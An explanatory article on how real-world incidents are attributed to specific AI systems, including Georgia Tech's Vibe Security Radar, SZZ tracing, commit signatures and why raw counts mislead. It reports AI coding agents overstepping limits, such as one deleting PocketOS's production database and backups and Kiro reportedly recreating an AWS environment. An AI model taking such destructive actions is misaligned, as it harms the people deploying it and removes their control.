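# Attributing real-world incidents to specific AI systems, and what the counts mean

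## What does it take to pin an incident on one AI system?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly contributed to actual harm. For example, a thief may get into a database through a flaw in AI-written code, or a teenager may die after months of conversation with a chatbot. Universities and public bodies now record such events, and some publish counts by tool or by company. Those counts depend on attribution, which means finding that a particular AI system produced an artifact (such as a piece of code, an image or a paragraph in a report) or took part in an event. Attribution alone does not show that the system caused the harm, nor do the counts show which system is the most dangerous.

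Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar tracks publicly listed software vulnerabilities introduced by AI-written code, and it found 35 for March 2026. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* lists 27 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 4 for GitHub Copilot, 2 for Devin, and one each for Aether and Cursor. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, attributed Claude Code's higher count mostly to visibility. Claude Code "always leaves a signature", he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, meaning a mark in a project's change history that names the tool, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The Register gave a different reason, the tool's surge in popularity. The counts alone can't distinguish these explanations from a third, that Claude Code introduces more vulnerabilities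 per change than its rivals do.

### Four findings behind one claim

Each entry in such a count also has to stand up by itself. "System X caused this" packs together four findings:

1. Somebody used AI in the work or conversation at issue.
2. The AI was this product, running this version of this model.
3. What the AI contributed led to the harm.
4. The harm happened the way the report describes it.

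If nobody used AI, there is no AI product to name and no AI contribution to trace. Otherwise, any one finding may not hold even when the others do, as well-known cases show.

An incident can be well documented while the use of AI in it remains a guess. In July 2025 Tea, an app on which women share notes about potential dates, leaked about 72,000 images, including some 13,000 selfies and photographs of identity documents. Digital Watch's *Women-only dating app Tea suffers catastrophic data leak* gave the cause as "unsecured AI-generated code", and Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) covered the accusation that the company had used "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software with little or no human review. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, thought the accusation wrong because the exposed storage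 system dated from before February 2024, when nobody could yet have vibe-coded an app like this. His argument has weaknesses too. The dates come from Tea itself, Digital Watch reported that some of the leaked documents were from 2025, and a second breach soon exposed over a million far more recent messages. Coding assistants that complete a line at a time were also on sale by 2023. The timing therefore makes vibe coding an unlikely cause of the first leak, but it doesn't prove that the code was written without AI.

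West Midlands Police in England made the opposite mistake, blaming a person for an AI error. Before a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025, the force gave the local safety advisory group a report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which never took place. The chief constable told members of parliament that his force did not use AI and blamed "one individual doing one Google search", according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke (2026), reports that another interviewee said the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. Without that interviewee's account, the error would have been recorded as a human one. The chief constable then apologised.

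Even when the product is known, the version may not be, and it can matter a great deal. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another had a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had sat idle for an hour. The third was an instruction to keep answers short. None affected the API, which outside software uses to call the same models directly. On 1 April, Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore behave quite differently in Claude Code than through the API, although the model was the same. A developer whose session went wrong that day after sitting idle could name the model correctly and still learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. Even Anthropic,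 which had all the logs, could not at first reproduce the faults in its own use and tests.

Causation is the hardest of the four to establish, as the police case shows. The advisory group confirmed its advice to admit no away fans on 16 October 2025. The force's oral briefing that day did not include the invented match. It appears in a written report of 24 October, and is one of eight inaccuracies that the inspector, Cooke, lists there. He adds that the inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend. The group also meant to use the written report to consider the question afresh, so the error may have helped to keep the ban in place. But Cooke's main diagnosis is confirmation bias among the police. On the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan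 Ban and Public Apology* (2026) says the false information "led to" the ban, which is a stronger claim than Cooke's dates support.

People sometimes disagree about an incident even when the facts about what caused it are fairly clear. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service went down. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

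Both accounts can be true, since tighter permissions would have blocked the deletion, and it probably would not have happened if a careful engineer had been doing the work instead of Kiro. Calling either one "the cause" means choosing whom to hold accountable, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, has an obvious interest in blaming the permissions. Its internal view may have been less settled. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), documents for a later meeting named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents until somebody deleted the reference. The OECD's monitor includes the outage under the heading *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026). That is defensible because an incident requires only a direct or indirect contribution from an AI system, but the listing does not establish how much of the blame belongs to Kiro.

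The harm can also turn out to be smaller than first recorded. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company eventually recovered the data, and advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot's own account. A language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation that may not match what happened inside it. The incident belongs in a count of outages, but not in a count of permanently lost databases.

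### Which "system"?

The PocketOS incident also shows how loose the word "system" is. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was using it through Cursor, another company's coding tool, which passed instructions to the model and carried out its commands. Railway, a cloud host, stored the data, and its interface let a single call delete the database and its backups together. The agent had also found an access token that allowed more than PocketOS realised.

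Headlines emphasized different parts of this chain. Skye Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* named the model. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* named neither model nor product in its headline and went straight on to the cloud provider's part. A database could correctly count the incident under Claude if it files cases by model, or under Cursor if it files them by product. These two kinds of total are easy to confuse. The Vibe Security Radar sorts by tool, so a vulnerability that a Claude model wrote inside Cursor belongs under Cursor, and the 27 entries for Claude Code in March are not a total for Claude.

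A provider makes an AI system available, and a deployer puts it to use. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic and Cursor's maker are both providers, at different layers, and PocketOS is the deployer. In the police case, Microsoft is the provider and the force is the deployer. Amazon was both with Kiro, which is partly why "user error" was an awkward defence. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires both providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents, but requires only providers to do so for the most powerful general-purpose models.

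### From single cases to counts

Even if all four findings held for every entry on a list, the totals would still be hard to compare. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes how much people use a system, how often that use does harm, and how readily anybody observes and reports the harm. They make the point mainly about trends over time, but it also applies to comparing two systems in the same month.

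The amount of use is the exposure, which they define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Its unit depends on the harm in question: commits for code (a commit is one recorded change to a software project), conversations for chatbots, miles for cars. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The capture probability is the chance that a harm, once it has happened, reaches the list under the right name. Put together:

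expected recorded count = exposure × harm rate × capture probability

If developers make a million commits with a tool and one commit in 10,000 introduces a vulnerability, about 100 vulnerabilities result. If each has a 40% chance of being listed under that tool's name, the list will include about 40 of them.

The probability that an incident database captures a given harm is often low, because the harm has to pass through several steps. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six: the harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive, that record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's scope. Even if 80% of the remaining cases passed each step, only about 26% would pass all six (0.8⁶).

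Here are three imaginary coding tools:

| Tool | Commits | Harm rate | Actual harms | Capture probability | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| B | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| C | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

A and B are equally harmful per commit, but A's count is ten times B's because A has five times the use and twice the visibility, neither of which is an extreme assumption. C is ten times as harmful per commit as A but has the same count. A reader who saw only the last column would rank B safest, with A and C tied behind it, even though A is as safe per commit as B and safer than C.

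In March 2026 Claude Code had 27 entries and Copilot had 4, but we can't tell from these counts alone which tool's code is more likely to contain a vulnerability. The ratio of the counts, 6.75, is the product of the ratios for exposure (commits made with each tool), harm rate (vulnerabilities per commit) and capture (the share of vulnerabilities that reach the list). Suppose developers made three times as many commits with Claude Code, and a vulnerability from Claude Code was 2.25 times as likely to reach the list. The harm rates would then be identical. If the capture ratio were higher than 2.25, Copilot would have the higher harm rate.

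The formula gives an expected count, and real counts vary around it. When harms are rare and independent, the typical variation is about the square root of the expected count, so a tool that should have 4 entries will often show 2 or 6. The gap between Devin's 2 entries and Cursor's 1 is well within chance. The formula also leaves out false entries. If someone had filed the Tea leak under a coding tool that was never used on the app, that tool's count would have included a harm it didn't cause.

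Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in government, research, finance and elsewhere. The uses they described for these numbers ranged from supporting advocacy to revising the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of the 44 people who answered the questionnaire, 95% said they would use other people's analyses if the methods were sound.

Which part of the formula matters depends on the decision. A company choosing a coding assistant needs the harm rate for work like its own. A regulator deciding where to send its few inspectors may care more about total harm, which is exposure times harm rate, and could reasonably start with a popular tool that has a low rate. An insurer setting a premium needs the rate and the cost of each harm. A journalist covering one event needs the four findings and mostly doesn't need the totals. Developers need to know what to fix.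 Zhao had this use in mind when he said, in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, that the field needs a way to learn which tools and habits of work "create the most risk". Comparing the risk of different tools requires harm rates, but a single well-traced vulnerability is already useful for learning about risky habits, because it shows a developer the faulty code and the change that introduced it.

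## How is a software vulnerability traced to the AI tool that wrote the code?

The Vibe Security Radar starts with published vulnerabilities. For each one, it looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, uses the project's history to find the earlier commit that introduced it, and checks that earlier commit for an AI tool's signature. If it finds one, a language model judges whether that commit caused the flaw. Each step misses some true cases, and most steps can also include false ones.

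### Finding the fix

The process starts with advisories, published notices that each describe a vulnerability, usually under a public identifier called a CVE. It therefore misses vulnerabilities that nobody has published. According to its method page, Vibe Security Radar downloads advisories in bulk from OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database, and follows links in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It includes advisories that GitHub's staff have not reviewed.

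Some published vulnerabilities don't exist. In July 2026 a batch of advisories appeared in a new GitHub repository, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine. Berger (2026), a researcher at the security firm JFrog, concluded in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that 54 of the 55 were fabricated. Berger compared six of the SQLite advisories with the source code of the versions they named. One attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers did not add until 2025, long after the named version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. A third described a fix in version 3.51.3, although that release did not change the file concerned. Berger also compiled the named versions with a tool that detects memory errors and ran each advisory's sample attack, but none caused a crash.

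The advisories got through because nobody had to check them. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that MITRE, the non-profit organisation that assigned the numbers, works on an "honor system", as do most other bodies that number flaws in other people's code. SQLite's lead developer wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that MITRE had not tried to contact the project. The NVD listed three of the six as critical, and the software company Red Hat at first gave one of those the maximum score of 10. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, days after it was published.

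Berger's tests leave little doubt that the six are false. The evidence that an AI wrote them is weaker. It consists of a result from GPTZero, which estimates whether a text is machine-written, and the invented functions, a typical language-model error. Berger did not identify the model.

These fakes appeared months after the radar's counts were published, and would have been unlikely to affect them anyway. Berger lists the lack of any linked commit among the signs of a fake, and the radar needs a fix to trace a vulnerability. A fake would most likely be counted through the radar's fallback, in which a language model searches a project's history for a plausible fix when the databases don't supply one. Invented advisories distort simpler statistics more, such as the number of vulnerabilities per project or per year.

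Requiring a fix also excludes many real vulnerabilities. By 24 March 2026, the *Vibe Security Radar*, a project of Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), had scanned 46,831 advisories and had a fix for 24% of them, or about 11,200, according to its dashboard. Closed-source products are excluded at this step because outsiders can't see their code or its history. Nobody has measured what share of the flaws in the missing three quarters AI tools wrote, so the radar's 78 cases can't be reliably adjusted for the loss. Dividing them by 0.24 gives 325, but that would be right only if the share were the same as in the advisories with a fix.

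A link in an advisory can also lead to the wrong commit. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied the commits that GitHub's advisories cite. These are usually fixes, but they can also be tests, release commits, or copies of a fix for older versions of the program. An investigator who traced the history of a commit that only changes a version number would not learn where the flaw came from.

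### Finding the commit that introduced the flaw

The next step uses a method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It relies on `git blame`, a standard command that shows, for every line of a file, which commit last changed it. Here is a made-up function of five lines that opens a report on a web server, with the blame label at the start of each line:

```
a1   def read_report(name):
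a1       folder = "/srv/reports/"
b2       path = folder + name
a1       with open(path) as file:
a1           return file.read()
```

A person wrote the function in commit a1, when its third line looked up `name` in a fixed list of reports. In commit b2, a developer using Claude Code removed the lookup so that any name would work. A visitor can now ask for a report called `../../etc/passwd`, where each `../` moves up one folder, and read the server's list of user accounts.

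Later, somebody fixes the flaw by replacing the third line with one that strips everything except the file name. SZZ runs `git blame` on the deleted line in the version just before the fix and gets commit b2. If b2 has a co-author line naming Claude, it becomes a candidate for the radar.

SZZ can easily pick the wrong commit. Suppose somebody renamed `folder` to `base` in a commit called c3 before the repair. The third line would then carry the label c3, and SZZ would identify c3 as the source of the vulnerability, even though it only changed a name. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) lists this as a known weakness of the method, along with "tangled" commits that mix several unrelated changes.

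Or suppose the repair left the third line alone and added a line above it that rejects any name containing a slash. The fix would have deleted nothing, so there would be no line to blame. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, point out that this happens when a fix adds a missing input check, which is a common kind of security repair. The method also fails if the repair is in a different file from the flaw, a case that *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) raises.

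Flaws of omission are especially hard to trace. *MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in Apache Syncope, a program for managing user accounts. Syncope kept a list of fields that searches were not allowed to use. The list left out security answers, so an attacker could work them out by watching which searches returned a result. The fix added the missing fields to the list. Before the fix, three commits had changed that line. The first created the list and introduced the flaw, the second lengthened the list, and the third only removed an unrelated entry. Plain blame would have stopped at the third commit. V-SZZ, a variant made for vulnerabilities, goes further back, but it stopped at the second because the original version of the line looked too different.

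Risse and Böhme ran the original SZZ on 200 fixes from the Linux kernel, whose developers often record which commit a fix repairs. Its precision was 0.49, meaning about half of the commits it picked were wrong, and its recall was 0.60, meaning it missed about four in ten of the right ones. An AI agent that could also search the history of the affected files did much better, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.76. Using the same model in an older method barely helped, so the gain came from letting the agent investigate.

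Accuracy also varies a lot between collections of vulnerabilities. Cao and colleagues scored methods by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The original SZZ scored 0.68 on 100 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, but only 0.13 on one set of 100 from Java programs. Their own method scored 0.74 and 0.38 on the same two sets. This could bias a comparison between AI tools. If developers mostly use one tool for C++ and another for Java, the first tool's flaws will be easier to trace.

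None of these scores applies directly to the radar, which uses its own version of SZZ. A language model first identifies the security-related files in the fix, and the radar runs blame only on those, which should remove some noise. Later checks can also reject a wrongly blamed commit, but they examine only signed commits that blame has already found, so they can't recover an origin that blame missed.

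Before those later checks, tracing probably attributes human-written flaws to AI more often than the reverse. Git blame returns the last change to a line, which is either the change that introduced the flaw or a later one, and AI signatures have only recently become common. If a person wrote a flaw in 2019 and Claude Code reformatted the line in 2026, git blame returns Claude Code's signed commit. The opposite mistake happens when a person tidies up a line that an AI tool wrote, but it is probably rarer for now.

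Moreover, blame can only find mistakes that somebody committed to the repository. Leith followed the development of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude and found that 14.3% of the code-generation events contained an error that the program's tests caught before any commit. Those errors did no harm, so a count of harms should leave them out. But leaving them out means that the radar measures how often mistakes get past the tool, its tests and its user, not how often the tool makes them.

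### Reading the signature

The commit blamed for a vulnerability sometimes combines several earlier commits. Developers usually propose their work as a pull request, a set of commits that others can review, and many projects squash the set into a single commit when they accept it. Suppose Claude Code signed one commit in a pull request and a person wrote the other nine. If the co-author line survives squashing, the tool appears to have contributed to all ten commits. The line may also disappear, and then the merged commit no longer shows that the tool was involved. Segal and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how the project composes the merged commit's message.

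When a pull request's commits have been squashed into one, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tries to recover the originals by requesting them from GitHub, according to its README (the project's introductory page). This only works if GitHub still has them. If a developer combined the commits before uploading them, the radar can't recover the originals.

The radar checks each commit for signatures that particular tools leave, such as co-author lines, bot email addresses and telltale phrases in the message. The method page lists 40 tools and excludes automation such as Dependabot, which opens routine updates and isn't an AI coding tool. The radar misses AI-written code when the tool leaves no signature or developers delete it. *Agent or Human?* (2026) notes that people revise agents' code after merging it, so even a genuine signature doesn't establish who wrote a given line.

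Signatures can also be false. Git doesn't verify co-author lines, so anyone can add one that names Claude. A search can also mistake a person for an AI tool. Segal and colleagues ran a similar search on the commits cited in GitHub's reviewed advisories and found 498 advisories with apparent signs of AI. Two of the researchers checked them by hand and threw out 29, because the "AI" was one of two human contributors who share the first name Devin with a coding agent. One of these contributors accounted for 28 of the 29.

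The radar's final check might not catch such a mix-up. According to the project's description, the check uses a model to assess whether the signed commit caused the flaw, and a commit by a person named Devin may well have caused it. There is no sign that this has happened in the radar's data, but Devin, the AI tool, had only two entries in March, so one active developer with the same name could have changed its count completely.

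### A language model as judge

By this point the radar has identified a flaw, its fix and at least one signed commit that touched the relevant code. According to the method page, a language model then assesses the case in two rounds. In the first, it reads the fix and records the type of vulnerability, its root cause and what the faulty code looked like. In the second, it uses that record to examine each signed commit and explain how, if at all, the commit led to the flaw. If it judges every commit "unrelated" or "unlikely", the radar drops the case. In the example above, the second round should find that c3 only renamed a variable.

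The project's pages give different accounts of which model does this. The method page names Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and notes that this lightweight model may misclassify borderline cases. The README describes a quick screening followed by an agent that can explore the repository with up to 50 tool calls, with a Claude agent as a fallback if the main model fails. On the dashboard, the most recent cases are labeled "GPT-5.4 High". Perhaps a lightweight model does the screening and a stronger one investigates, or perhaps the project switched to a stronger model and didn't update the old description. A change of model partway through could distort the trend by raising or lowering the monthly counts even if the code stayed the same.

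The pages also describe the test differently. According to the method page, the model decides whether the commit "actually introduced" the vulnerability, while according to the README, the agent decides whether AI-authored code helped cause it. Suppose a person wrote an unsafe function for internal use, and Claude Code later connected it to a public web page. Claude Code's commit helped cause the vulnerability but didn't introduce the unsafe code. A judge following the README would keep this case, but one following the method page might drop it.

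According to the README, the screening has a precision of about 80%, so about one in five of the cases that pass it should have been rejected. The deeper investigation is meant to remove these. The README, method page and dashboard give no precision for the cases that remain, and no estimate of how many true cases the models reject. A published sample that people had checked by hand, as Segal and colleagues checked theirs, would help more than another model.

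### What the radar has found

The radar covers advisories from May 2025 onwards. By 20 March 2026 it had found 74 cases, with about 18 in 2025, 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech rated 14 of the 74 critical and 25 high. The dashboard showed 78 cases on 24 March.

The figure of 35 therefore covers only part of March, although Georgia Tech repeated it on 13 April as if it were the month's total. Each vulnerability is also counted in the month it became public, and the code may be much older. Some of the rise must come from the general growth in advisories during 2026.

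Secondary reports seem to disagree about the split by tool. Intelligibberish's *AI Coding Tools Are Flooding Open Source With Security Holes* gives 49 cases for Claude Code and 15 for GitHub Copilot, while The Register's list has 27 and 4. The first pair is out of all 74 cases. The second is out of March's 35, as Antunovic, in *The Georgia Tech CVE Data Shows AI Code Tools Have a Volume*, also reports for Claude Code. If both reports used the same version of the data, subtraction gives the split for the earlier months:

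| Tool | All cases to 20 March 2026 | March only | Before March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 49 | 27 | 22 |
| GitHub Copilot | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Others | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 74 | 35 | 39 |

Claude Code's share of the cases rose from 56% before March to 77% in March, while Copilot's fell from 28% to 11%. Little can be concluded from this change, because many of the cases come from the same few projects and so are not independent. Half of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard come from one project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, and all five are attributed to Claude Code. One team's choice of tool can therefore visibly change the shares.

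Most of the commits that Segal and colleagues studied, in data running to September 2026, repaired vulnerabilities. Of the 448 advisories that cited a commit directly crediting an AI tool, 306 (68%) named Claude. Claude Code has a similar share, 66%, of the radar's 74 cases of signed flaws. The shares would be similar if both counts mainly reflected how often each tool's name appears in commits. If Claude Code wrote unusually dangerous code, its share of the flaws should be clearly larger than its share of the repairs. This comparison is only suggestive because the periods and the rules for detecting signatures differ, but it is better evidence than the radar's count alone.

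Zhao thinks the true number of cases is five to ten times what the radar detects, or "roughly 400 to 700" across open-source software. The multiplier is a judgment based on projects like OpenClaw, which had over 300 advisories and, according to Zhao, relied heavily on vibe coding. The radar could confirm only about 20 of them as involving AI-written code, because the developers had removed most of the AI tools' signatures. Five to ten times 20 is 100 to 200, so the multiplier would fit OpenClaw if AI had written between a third and two thirds of its flaws, which is plausible for a project that used AI so heavily. The multiplier could be much lower in the rest of open-source software, where projects may use less AI or keep the signatures. It could also be higher in projects whose developers rely on tools that don't leave signatures.

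Classifying the code itself could replace the guess with a measurement. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) did this kind of classification for more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, and Zhao's team is working on similar models. For now, the README calls the radar's numbers "a strict lower bound". This is very likely true of the total in practice, because the cases the radar misses almost certainly outnumber those it wrongly includes. It is less certain for a single tool. Cursor had one entry in March, and if the judge got that one wrong, the correct count from the radar's own evidence would be zero.

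## Why do tools that sign their work collect more blame?

The Vibe Security Radar can list a vulnerability under a tool's name only if the commit that introduced it still carries that name. Suppose two coding tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities, and the rest of the tracing works perfectly. If the first tool signs 95% of its commits and the second signs 10%, the tracker will show about 95 vulnerabilities for the first and 10 for the second. Even if the second tool introduced 900 vulnerabilities, the tracker would show only about 90 of them, which is still fewer than it shows for the first.

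This arithmetic assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a tool's flawed commits carry a signature as often as its sound ones. Teams that keep signatures may also review AI-written code more carefully, which would make flaws more common among unsigned commits. The counts can also change without any change in the code. If the second tool's maker turned signing on for everyone and 95% of its commits then carried a signature, its count would rise from 10 to 95, and the tool would seem to have become more dangerous.

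### How a tool's name gets into a commit

A commit records an author, a committer (whoever saved the change to the project) and a free-text message, and a tool's name can appear in any of them. Some tools commit through a bot account of their own. Others leave the developer as the author and add a line to the message. It may be a phrase such as "Generated with Claude Code", or a co-author line, which has a fixed format so that sites like GitHub can list everyone who worked on a change. A signed Claude Code commit might have this message:

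```
Check report names before opening files

Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The line names whichever model made the commit, according to VelvetShark, a personal blog that updated its guide to the setting in November 2026. An investigator can therefore identify the model as well as the tool.

Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 lists the co-author line as on by default. By June 2026, Anthropic had a broader setting called `attribution`, with separate texts for commits and pull requests. Users can change these texts to anything, and VelvetShark gives a one-line change that removes the signature.

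Claude Code reads its settings in layers, and a developer's general preferences have the lowest priority. A settings file stored in a project overrides them for everyone working on that project, unless someone makes an exception on their own machine. An organisation can also impose a setting that its staff can't override. One person can therefore remove the signature from a whole project's or company's commits. As a result, missing signatures are concentrated in particular projects and companies, and a single large project can affect a tool's count more than hundreds of developers who opt out individually.

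Cursor also adds a line to commits, and *Agent or Human?* notes that both users and administrators can turn it off.

GitHub Copilot is harder to describe because several products share the name and sign their work differently. The cloud agent, which works on tasks in the background, leaves the fullest record. Copilot is the author of each of its commits, and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit message now also includes a permanent link to the agent's session log, so a reviewer can look up why the agent made a change.

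Copilot usually leaves no mark when people use it inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) introduced a setting that controls whether the editor adds a Copilot co-author line. With `off`, the original default, it adds nothing. With `chatAndAgent`, it adds the line if the code came from Copilot's chat or agent mode. With `all`, it also adds the line for inline suggestions, the short completions that appear while a developer types.

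Zhao's remark that inline suggestions leave no trace is therefore true of the original default, but not of every setting. Even with `all`, the editor adds the line only to commits made inside it, so a suggestion accepted in Visual Studio Code leaves no trace if the developer commits from the command line.

Microsoft then changed the default in three consecutive releases, as *Agent or Human?* points out. Here is the sequence:

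| Time (2026) | Default | Commits that should get a Copilot line |
|---|---|---|
| March | `off` | None |
| April | `all` | Any with AI-generated code, including inline suggestions |
| Late April | `chatAndAgent` | Those with code from Copilot's chat or agent mode |
| May | `off` | None |

A Microsoft product manager proposed the switch to `all`, and a colleague merged it on 16 April without a release note, according to It's FOSS. Copilot's name then appeared on commits that people had written entirely without it, even where they had disabled it. Some users deleted the line by hand but found it back in the message after publishing, according to heise online's *WTF*. In 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, a project at the mobile-network standards body set out to remove a false Copilot line from one commit. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports the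 return to `off`.

A signature search therefore misses most of Copilot's work in the editor, but for a few weeks in spring it would also have attributed code that people wrote by hand to Copilot. If one of those commits contained a flaw, the radar could list the flaw under Copilot, since its final check is whether the commit caused it. These false entries would appear over many later months, because the radar dates a vulnerability by when it became public.

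### Signatures that disappear or go unnoticed

Squashing a pull request can also remove a signature that the developer kept. If projects using the first tool in the example lost the signature in four out of ten merges, the tool's visible count would fall from 95 to 57, even though it signed as many commits as before.

Searches can also miss a signature that is in an unexpected place. In *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, Tietze (2025) argues that developers should let Claude Code be the author of what it writes, and gives settings that put its name in the author and committer fields and turn off the co-author line. *Agent or Human?* recognises Claude Code only by that line, and Segal and colleagues' list of bot names does not include "Claude Code". A developer who followed Tietze's advice would be more open about using AI than most, but both searches would probably miss the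 commits. The radar has a better chance of finding these commits because it also checks email addresses.

Pull requests have the same problem. Researchers often study coding agents with AIDev, a large collection of pull requests labeled by who wrote them. *Agent or Human?* reports that 5.0% of 6,618 AIDev pull requests labeled as human contained an explicit agent identifier.

### Claude leads in repairs too

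Claude's share of the signed repairs that Segal and colleagues found is close to Claude Code's share of the radar's signed flaws. Their search method helps to explain why Claude comes first. They collected the 35,774 advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed by 23 September 2026, searched the histories of 7,643 repositories for signs of coding agents, and kept the commits that an advisory cited. They accepted four kinds of evidence:

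- **Message:** a co-author line, a phrase such as "AI-generated", or standard Copilot wording such as "Apply Copilot suggestion".
- **Bot account:** an author or committer name that exactly matches a known AI account.
- **Instruction file:** a new file of instructions for agents, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`.
- **Configuration file:** new settings for a particular tool, for example in a folder called `.claude` or `.cursor`.

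A commit message or bot account that names an agent is direct evidence that the agent took part in the commit. An instruction or configuration file shows only that somebody was preparing the project for an agent. After a manual check, 448 advisories had direct evidence and another 21 had only a file. Segal and colleagues consider an exact bot name stronger evidence than a message, but messages supported 447 of the 448 advisories and bot accounts supported just four. The totals by tool therefore depend heavily on which tools add a line to the commit message by default.

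Of the 448 advisories, 306 credit Claude, 57 credit Copilot, 42 credit Cursor, and 12 credit Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another 31 credit AI without naming a tool. Claude ranks first in both signed repairs and signed flaws, so someone could conclude that it does the most for open-source security or the most damage to it, depending on which they counted.

Copilot accounts for 13% of the signed repairs and 20% of the signed flaws, a wider gap than Claude's. This is weak evidence that its record is worse than Claude's, because the 20% is only 15 cases and the radar's data stop in March 2026, while the repairs run to September. Copilot's share of the radar's cases was already much lower in March than before.

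Comparing repairs with flaws can't show whether a tool leads both lists because it is popular or because it signs its work more often. A very popular tool would lead both even if it signed no more often than its rivals. Segal and colleagues warn against reading their counts as market shares or as a measure of security quality, because tools differ in how consistently they sign and the researchers' search favors distinctive names.

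The share of reviewed advisories with signs of AI rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in 2026, and the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9% from July to September. This trend is just as hard to interpret, because either more AI use or more consistent signing would produce it.

Signed repairs aren't a random sample of repairs, either. The vulnerabilities concerned were about as severe as others from the same months, with 53% rated high or critical against 50%. But 11.1% of them, against 5.4% of the others, involved server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Segal and colleagues suggest this may be due to the kinds of projects that adopted agents early. If so, a count of signed flaws could also reflect those projects more than the tools.

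### Two Devins and OpenClaw

One person or project can badly distort a count based on signatures. Segal and colleagues' search mistook two people named Devin for the coding agent, and one of them appeared in 32 advisories. The researchers kept four of these because the commits separately mentioned AI assistance. Their manual check left the real Devin agent with three advisories. Without that check, it would have had at least 32, well ahead of Codex, and about nine in ten of them would have involved work done by people. Claude is also a first name, but the check found no such confusion there.

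Missing signatures can cause the opposite error, an undercount. OpenClaw's developers had removed most of the signatures, and the radar could confirm only about 20 of the project's more than 300 advisories. By September the project had 629 reviewed advisories, more than any other in Segal and colleagues' data.

Suppose AI tools introduced half of the first 300 flaws. The radar would then have found about 20 of those 150, or 13%, and those 20 would be more than a quarter of its 74 cases. If the project had kept every signature and the radar had traced all 150, the radar's total would have nearly tripled to 204. Nearly three quarters of the cases would then have come from one project, and its developers' favorite tool would probably have topped the list, however safe it was elsewhere.

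### The incentive to stop signing

If signing brings blame, a vendor can reduce the blame by having its tool sign less. The first tool in the example could cut its count from 95 to 10 by signing only 10% of its commits, without fixing any flaws. Its rival would have no reason to sign more. This incentive grows as buyers take such rankings more seriously.

There is little sign that vendors have stopped signing by default to avoid blame. VelvetShark still described Claude Code's signature as the default in November 2026, months after the radar's counts made the news. Microsoft did withdraw its default, but after complaints about false credit and the lack of notice. According to Windows Central, the Microsoft developer who had merged the original change said some customers expected the feature and many similar tools had it. Vendors may also like the publicity, since GitHub lists Claude as a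 contributor to projects that keep the signature.

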